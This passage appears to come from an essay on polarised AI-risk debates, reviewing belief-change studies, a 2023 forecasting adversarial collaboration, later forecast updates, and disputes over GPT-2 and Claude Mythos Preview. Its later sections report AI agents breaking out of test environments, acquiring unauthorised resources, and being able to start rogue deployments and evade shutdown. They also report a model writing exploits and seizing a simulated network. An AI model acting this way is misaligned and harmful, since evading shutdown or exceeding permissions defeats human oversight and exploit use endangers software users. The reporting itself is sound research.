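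The adversaries first had to agree on what to measure. They listed 44 measures of rigidity from earlier research, rated each one independently, and threw out every measure that any of them thought was flawed. Only one survived, which was how much people change a political belief when they see evidence against it or for it. They tested pairs of statements on about 2,000 people to find ones in which one statement appealed to the left and the other to the right. One pair was that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. The researchers also chose sources, mostly universities, that left and right trusted about equally.

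In the main studies, each participant saw one statement from each pair and rated its accuracy from 0 to 100. They then read evidence supporting the statement and rated it again. The second study presented the evidence as a blog post and recruited extra people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative. The ranges below show how the results varied between topics:

| | First study | Second study |
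|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,455 | 3,726 |
| Moved towards the evidence | 58–68% | 54–67% |
| Did not move | 11–24% | 22–35% |
| Moved away from it | 18–25% | 11–17% |

Most people therefore moved towards the evidence, but a noticeable minority moved away from it. Some of that minority may just have given a slightly different number the second time. The studies cannot rule this out because they had no group that rated the statements twice without seeing evidence.

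Ideology made very little difference. In the first study, liberals moved about 20 points on average and conservatives about 18, and in the second they moved about 15 and 13. Across both studies, people one standard deviation more politically extreme than average moved only 1.0 to 1.5 points less. The researchers agreed on these numbers but accepted that people could still interpret them differently. Those who think conservatives are more rigid can point out that the small differences mostly ran in that direction, while those who think both sides are equally rigid can point out how small they were.

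The result makes it hard to believe that people with strong political identities are generally unmoved by evidence. It is weaker evidence about people with strong views on AI, because the study didn't select participants for those views. Bowes and colleagues also warn that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and the study didn't check whether the new beliefs lasted. Ideology might matter far more on a topic that is especially sensitive for one side.

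### When the evidence comes from an opponent

These experiments are evidence against the idea that unwelcome facts usually harden people's views, but they hardly test Salamon's model or Hoffman's. Reading a paragraph from a university in a survey is not much like having an argument, because nobody calls the participants fools and their friends aren't watching.

In *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading*, Yang, Qureshi and Zaman (2020) came closer to a real argument by using automated Twitter accounts to expose people with anti-immigration views to the opposite opinion. When an account made contact with the subjects and posted only pro-immigration messages, the subjects began to use extreme anti-immigration language more often than a control group did. Yang and colleagues acknowledge many limitations. The study measured language, and people may use harsher words without becoming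 surer of their beliefs. But hostility is part of what makes a scissor statement, so the harsher language matters even if the subjects' beliefs didn't change.

Values may provoke more resistance than facts. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), participants talked with a chatbot that used only factual information but framed it around particular values. The researchers report a form of backfire, which they attribute to people feeling that opposing values threatened their own. If the same happens in arguments about AI, a report on misuse will persuade Robert less when it is part of a case for trusting large companies.

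These findings fit Salamon and Hoffman's account better than a simple account of motivated reasoning, because the trouble seems to start when information is presented as belonging to one side. But none of them tests the central step in Salamon's model. Researchers could test it by pairing people like Susan with either the staunchest supporters of open weights or supporters who understand misuse, then asking them whether the other side has anything to teach them. If the model is right, those paired with the staunchest supporters will be less likely to say yes.

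### Ways to keep talking

One proposed remedy is to state the other side's view in a way that side would accept. A demanding version is the Intellectual Turing Test, in which a person tries to explain an opposing view so well that readers can't tell them from a real believer. If Susan tried this with Robert's view, she would learn more by asking what frightens him about a restricted release than by asking why misuse doesn't frighten him, which would only show her his blind spot again. One suggestion in the discussion of Salamon's post was to assume that people on the other side are mostly voting against something, and are right about what is wrong with it.

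The evidence for this remedy is mostly personal experience. One commenter recommended the test because it doesn't require emotional commitment to the other view, though they admitted to sometimes sneering inwardly. Another found that people listen more readily once they feel understood. Even an accurate summary of the other side's view may not end a disagreement. The forecasters in the study that supplied Sam's and Clara's figures could summarise each other's arguments and still disagreed.

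In deep canvassing, a canvasser avoids argument, has a friendly, personal conversation with someone, and leaves them to change their own mind. The commenter who recommended it thought it was the best way known to change political beliefs, but called the data scant. The commenter was thinking of its success in increasing acceptance of LGBTQ people. The method might work only for opinions about groups of people, so it is doubtful that it would change anyone's forecast of what AI will do. It might still reduce the hostility between the two camps, because "doomers" and "accelerationists" are groups of people too.

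Salamon proposes that Susan stop concentrating on Robert and study what is setting them against each other. Someone watching an advertisement for sugary snacks can focus on the smiling person on the screen, or can notice how the advertisement is designed to trick them. Similarly, Susan and Robert could treat the split as a trick played on both of them and figure out together how it works. They might begin by banning the words "safety" and "openness" from their conversation, so that each had to say which danger they meant.

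Nobody has tested this proposal, and Alexander's narrator would expect it to fail, because knowing about the effect gives no protection in the story. Another commenter doubted that Robert was the main obstacle. Susan's friends may punish her for taking him seriously, the commenter argued, so she might do better to look first at how her own side keeps the quarrel going. Salamon agreed that the risk of punishment was real, but hoped that Susan's friends would feel less threatened if she asked how the trick works than if she asked whether Robert is right.

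Many people don't want to empathise with an opponent. One commenter had found that calls for empathy usually met with indifference or hostility, and compared the situation to a police interview. At some point the interrogator stops being nice and contradicts everything the suspect says, even when video already proves the suspect's guilt, because an unchallenged suspect gains confidence and keeps lying. Susan may feel the same way about Robert. If she listens kindly, he and his allies may take it as a sign that they are winning.

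Salamon's answer was to ask people for a smaller concession. Susan can admit that she may be blind to the risk of concentrated control without admitting that misuse doesn't matter or that Robert understands misuse.

That is a sensible reply, but it works better in private than in public. If Susan tells Robert over coffee that concentrated control worries her too, she gives up very little. If she writes it online during a fight over a model release, supporters of open weights may quote it as proof that even their opponents agree with them, and her friends will have some reason to be annoyed.

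Another commenter suspected that people can't be so selective, because they don't neatly separate facts from values and plans. Susan might have to take on some of Robert's values, at least for a while, to understand him well enough to discover her own blind spot, and she would have to do this during a conflict that feels dangerous. Salamon replied that studying the trick might avoid this problem, since Susan would never have to imagine that open weights were a great idea.

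## What happened when the two sides examined the evidence together

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people with opposing views about threats to humanity could persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Over four stages, they worked in teams to revise their forecasts and written reasons, and they could win a prize for good reasons.

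After months of debate, the two groups were still far apart on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For catastrophe more broadly, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so their dispute seemed to be about the longer term.

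Some readers blamed the tournament. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while working on a dozen other questions. One participant noticed that the teams wrote fewer comments over time, and another saw nobody with substantial machine learning expertise.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned

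The institute responded with an adversarial collaboration on AI alone, which ran in April and May 2023. It reported the results in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published them in December 2025. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued well for that estimate. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people or a world economy producing less than $1 trillion a year.

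For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each of them also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 hardly met:

| | At the start | At the end |
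|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it is hard to say whether they moved as a group. The concerned did move, with six lowering their forecasts and nobody raising one, but the sceptics had little to do with it. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered their forecasts because policymakers and the public were responding to AI. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

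Adversarial collaborations in other fields often don't change participants' minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they hadn't, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

The organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so the group doesn't represent everyone on either side, and the size of the gap is weak evidence of how far apart experts usually are. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, paid for the study. Its staff also recommended or approved experts for the concerned side and suggested reading for the sceptics. The concerned participants therefore came largely from one intellectual circle, though none of these links shows that anyone's forecast was biased.

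### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting gap. The two sides might not have taken in each other's arguments, or they might disagree about what will happen by 2030, about what will happen in the longer run, or about matters well beyond AI.

A survey at the end gave moderate evidence that the two sides weren't disagreeing because they misunderstood each other. Participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. For example, both groups wrote that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everybody, and that the concerned thought nobody knew how to make an advanced AI safe.

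A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned view left out the first argument on the concerned side's list, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The omission matters because the sceptics' main argument was the opposite, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, called the two habits of thought "default-success" and "default-failure". At least one sceptic had heard the concerned side's argument on a call, so the omission may reflect what the sceptics found persuasive more than what they knew. The researchers compared the lists themselves and didn't test whether readers could tell a sceptic's summary of the concerned view from one written by someone who held it.

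The participants mostly got on. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. Moderators had to step in a few times when an exchange turned combative. The two groups disagreed enormously before and after, but arguing didn't turn most of them against each other, so the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe was not a scissor statement among these people. However, the organisers had looked for collaborative people and paid them to take part, and few arguments about AI happen under such good conditions.

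### What an answer by 2030 would be worth

If the two sides differed only in what they expected over the next few years, events would soon show who was right. To test this, the organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into precise questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and how likely they would then consider a catastrophe. The researchers then calculated how likely participants would consider a catastrophe if the answer was no.

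They rated each question by its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If a yes on the second question would raise her chance of catastrophe to 28%, a no would have to lower it to 15.7%, because the two results, weighted by probability, must average 20%.

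The researchers score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and all others score less. Without the answer, Clara expects to score

0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.8 × log 0.8 = −0.2173

The same sum gives −0.2575 after a yes and −0.1887 after a no. Weighted by the 35% chance of a yes and the 65% chance of a no, these average −0.2128. The answer is therefore worth 0.0045 to Clara, or about 2% of the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That would make the question one of the better ones in the study for someone on the concerned side.

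A question is useless to someone whose forecast would stay the same whatever the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public copy of the study's data, includes a sceptic called Eve who gave a 15% chance to a wave of serious cyberattacks but would keep a 3% forecast of catastrophe whether or not the attacks happened. Questions on several popular topics were also useless to the median person in both groups, including whether American economic growth would average 4% and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before deployment.

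The most informative questions for each side were about people they already trusted. The concerned group cared most about whether prominent alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the danger, which would cut the group's median to 6%. The same change would not have moved the median sceptic. The sceptics cared most about whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating such a change of mind as a sign of convincing new evidence, not simply planning to adopt other people's opinions. But it also means that each side could remain unconvinced when the other side's experts changed their minds.

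Value of discrimination measures how much closer an answer would bring two people. The question that did best on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate by itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. For the pair in the middle of the ranking, Blake and Yael, the forecasts were:

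| | Chance of a yes | Now | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The researchers combined the two estimates of the chance of a yes by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22%. The expected gap is then 22% of 30.3 plus 78% of 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used to measure disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%, which is where the headline result that the best crux would close only about 5% of the gap comes from.

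The figure is so small partly because a yes answer would push Blake and Yael further apart. Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react. A no answer would bring them closer, but only because Yael would relax a little after some years without bad news. Other sceptics would react more strongly to a yes. The group's median would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance, so this rise added little to the expected change.

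Probability theory also limits how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by likelihood, would then exceed 0.1%.

The 5% rests on participants' predictions of how they would react to events, and those predictions were not very reliable. Participants twice considered whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The concerned group's median credence in catastrophe after a yes was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, so a yes went from raising their forecasts to lowering them. The concerned also tended to say that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them then lowered their forecasts because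 politicians had started to pay attention. The researchers also didn't ask how participants would react to several surprising events together. Events by 2030 could therefore change minds less than the 5% suggests, or much more.

One question was whether AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. In 2023 the median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 appears to make the answer yes. But neither side had expected the answer to change its estimate of the danger much. After a yes, the sceptics' median estimate would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group's would be 20%, slightly lower than after a no.

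### A thousand years instead of eighty

The two sides came much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a group of bad outcomes from AI. These were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median answers were:

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
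|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Each row is a separate median, so the first three don't add up to the last. The concerned group placed most of the risk in this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium.

Whether this agreement comes mostly from the longer period or from including milder harms depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. When milder harms were included, it was about five times as high for the same date and only a third higher over a thousand years. Measured as a ratio, then, most of the narrowing came from including milder harms. In percentage points, however, including them widened the gap from 20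 to 27, and the longer period then cut it to 10.

The sceptics also expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. In this respect the sceptics resembled Yann LeCun more than Melanie Mitchell in the 2023 debate. But they thought AI would take far longer to replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045.

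When the researchers asked what would hold AI back for centuries, sceptics said that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, while the concerned gave 4%. The concerned also thought an advanced AI would very probably develop goals that made human extinction useful or acceptable to it. The sceptics agreed that this was possible, but saw no good reason to think such goals were more likely than others.

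### Different ideas of a good argument

The two sides disagreed partly about what kind of evidence to trust. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous before becoming much more worried. The concerned started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would wipe out humanity, and the concerned to the claim that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

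Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. One reader of the institute's summary replied that nobody could know that without checking how the concerned reason about other subjects. If they trust long chains of theory only when the subject is AI, the reader argued, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested, more charitably, that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory because the historical evidence points the other way. The first reader accepted this but didn't think it helped the concerned much, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade a group chosen for their accurate predictions.

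That last point would be stronger if the sceptics' record covered questions like this one. Most evidence about superforecasters' skill comes from geopolitical questions that were resolved within two years, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades. The study also asked only about AI, so it can't show whether the same people would divide the same way over, say, the long-term effects of genetic engineering.

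Someone's forecast also doesn't show how much evidence they have for it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a feared outcome and how strong it is against. A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% might have good evidence that it won't happen, or might have seen little evidence that it will. The study's tables would show the same forecast for both sceptics, but new evidence should change the second one's forecast much more.

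### People who are new to the arguments

All 22 participants had either thought about AI risk for years or spent weeks studying it, which may partly explain why argument changed their views so little. Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a more mixed audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put questions and counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

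About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They gave the probability of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
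|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, familiarity with the subject was not significantly related to how worried people were. Afterwards, those who knew less about it tended to be more worried than those who knew more. This is roughly what Bayes' rule would predict if the talk was new evidence for some of the audience and already familiar to the rest. The same pattern could also appear if people who know a subject well have stopped listening. The fall in worry among the experts means very little, since it comes from two people.

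Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Discussion can therefore make people more confident without splitting them into two camps, at least when nearly everyone who changes their answer shifts in the same direction.

The event was a poor test of whether argument changes minds in general. The attendees had chosen to go to a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their estimates were already very high. There was no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt pressure to report more worry after hearing the speaker. Soares, one of the paper's two authors, also co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI is extremely dangerous.

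### How the leading crux stands in 2026

The study's leading crux involves three abilities: acquiring and managing resources, evading shutdown and adapting to new problems. METR (2024) calls this group of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". Since the study, METR has found some of these abilities in AI systems, but not all three.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary of the report, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which they would run without permission, but they couldn't have made those deployments very robust against active efforts to shut them down. The crux requires AI to evade shutdown successfully, so this finding would not count as a yes.

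Even so, a yes now looks much more likely than the 1% that the median sceptic gave it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that can recreate complex programs, a task that would take humans weeks. It also describes incidents in which agents knowingly went beyond what their users wanted, for example by breaking out of restricted test environments or acquiring resources they were not meant to have. Companies have released stronger models since then, and the question stays open until the end of 2030.

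A yes might settle less of the disagreement than it seems to. One sceptic, James, pointed out in 2023 that AI might pass the test "only barely", and that a yes would probably make people strengthen their safeguards. Some of the concerned said a yes would reassure them slightly, because it would mean testers were catching dangerous abilities in time.

### What the first results showed

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

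| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This is some evidence against the sceptics' view of AI, since they were calm partly because they expected progress to be slow. It doesn't affect their other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everybody. The four results are also closer to one piece of evidence than four, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

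Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

People who gave long-term catastrophe a high probability also forecast these short-range questions about as accurately as people who gave it a low one, with all the correlations close to zero. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, so the analysis could have missed a modest link between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. But neither side can yet cite its track record as evidence that it is right about 2100.

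### Minds that changed with events

Forecasters do change their minds about AI when the technology changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and other groups. In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, panellists used a ten-point scale to predict how much AI would affect society by 2040. A technology as important as credit cards scores 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers when it was asked the same question again in April and May 2026.

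Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups shrank by about half in nine months, without any organised debate. Of the 264, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer.

The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. Their median date for an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours is 2028, while the experts' is 2030. The panel defined AGI, roughly, as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Both groups thought there was an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree AGI existed. If so, the median superforecaster expected that agreement in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

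People who expected AI to matter more were not necessarily more pessimistic about it. About 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public.

Several well-known forecasters made larger changes to their forecasts in November 2026. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the update's authors now expected AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. According to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"*, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

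Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics. Others expected slower progress, including the researcher Ege Erdil, who gave 2040 as a median date for full automation in a debate Patel published later that month.

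These people were responding to what AI had done, which fits the 2023 sceptics' statement that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. But they changed their minds about when powerful AI would arrive, which is only part of the dispute. The AI Futures Project was already worried about AI, so its new dates aren't evidence that the two sides are getting closer to agreement.

### How much the speed of progress matters

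LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, measured how far expectations about speed affect expectations about danger. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe related to AI in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. They did this for a world where AI was still only a capable assistant by 2030, and for one where it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert's answers were:

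| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert therefore thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe this century about five times as likely. But the concerned group's forecast in 2023 was about 170 times the sceptics'. If the sceptics accepted that progress would be rapid and multiplied their forecast by five, the concerned group's would still be more than 30 times as high. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and different definitions of catastrophe.

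The panellists' written reasons suggest that the rest of the gap comes from disagreement about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress was more dangerous because it left society less time to adapt, but some panellists expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action first. Several sceptics had given much the same reason for their low forecasts in 2023.

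## How each side read the evidence on particular model releases

Tests and events can already provide evidence about whether a model is too dangerous to release, whereas nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon. Tests have settled a good deal in the disputes so far, but events have settled much less, because a release followed by no apparent harm has more than one explanation.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. The company published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

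When the delayed full release of GPT-2 caused no obvious harm, sceptics could take this as proof of a false alarm, and OpenAI could reply that the delay had given people time to prepare. The sceptics were probably right about that model, since by today's standards it wrote too poorly to do much harm. But nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model immediately.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, thinks some of the people who announced GPT-2 have repeated the same trick ever since. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write that announcement and later founded Anthropic with others. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus sums up their method as "scare, hype, release".

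### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could start fixing their systems before similar models became common.

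Anthropic predicted that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences could be severe. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, its researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might have the advantage at first if AI companies were careless. None of these predictions implied a disaster while access stayed restricted, so the lack of one that spring was hardly evidence against them.

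The first evidence came from Anthropic's own tests. An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the owner doesn't want. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Carlini and colleagues also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got no further than the third step, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs. Engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later gave this skill as a main reason for the restricted release.

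Outsiders couldn't check most of this, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged the problem and published hashes of some reports. These short codes will let anyone confirm later that Anthropic hasn't altered the reports since April. Even so, some outsiders were persuaded at once. That same day, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote in the title of a post that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

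### The case against the alarm

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus objected that the testers had switched off a protection that real systems have, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. But he accepted that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and technical defences.

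The computer scientist Cal Newport also thought the change was gradual. His article *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* pointed out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 serious flaws. On a well-known security test, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos 83.1%, which Newport called solid incremental progress. But Mythos failed about half as often, so it's hard to tell from the scores alone whether the step was small.

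Newport put more weight on attempts to repeat the findings with cheap models. Stanislav Fort, of the security company AISLE, gave eight existing models the piece of code that contained one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and all eight found it. Newport also cited a similar result from the head of the AI company Hugging Face. A reader replied that both results came from the same experiment, which Newport had counted twice, and that the test had been much too easy. According to AISLE's own write-up, the models received the faulty function directly, often with a hint, which is a different task from searching a whole program for a flaw nobody has located. AISLE argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search in a similar way. This is partly right, because Anthropic's researchers had Mythos rank a program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws and then search them one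 at a time, though a file is still much more to search than one function.

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* reports her complaint that Anthropic gave neither a comparison with existing automated tools nor a false-positive rate, which would show how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. Someone who has to check a thousand reports to find ten real flaws may be better off without the tool. Khlaaf added that withholding the model made Anthropic look responsible while preventing experts from testing its claims.

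Anthropic had published a figure similar to a false-positive rate. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, but this doesn't show how many reports were wrong altogether. Carlini and colleagues said they had met no false positives on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, because a separate tool automatically confirms the kind of error reported there. Other kinds of flaw are harder to confirm.

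### What outside testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview directly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The testers also ran a simulated attack on a company network that they thought would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

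These results also gave Marcus some support. No one was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against good defences.

In June, the research group Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about fifteen security tests into one scale and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). It also traced part of the dispute to ordinary problems with testing. Some people had said that Mythos was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had launched without a catastrophe. That was roughly true of an early version of Mythos that some testers had used. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger,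 but several popular tests were too easy to show the difference.

Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use for this work, so people may have found more flaws because they were looking harder. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools, although curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both said there had been few false alarms overall.

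Newport may therefore be right that progress in finding flaws was steady, but he is wrong about progress in exploiting them. Epoch concluded that the danger wasn't just hype, and that wide access to such abilities would probably cause many more successful attacks unless people fixed flaws much faster. The second conclusion is a forecast that no test of the model could confirm.

### The June release

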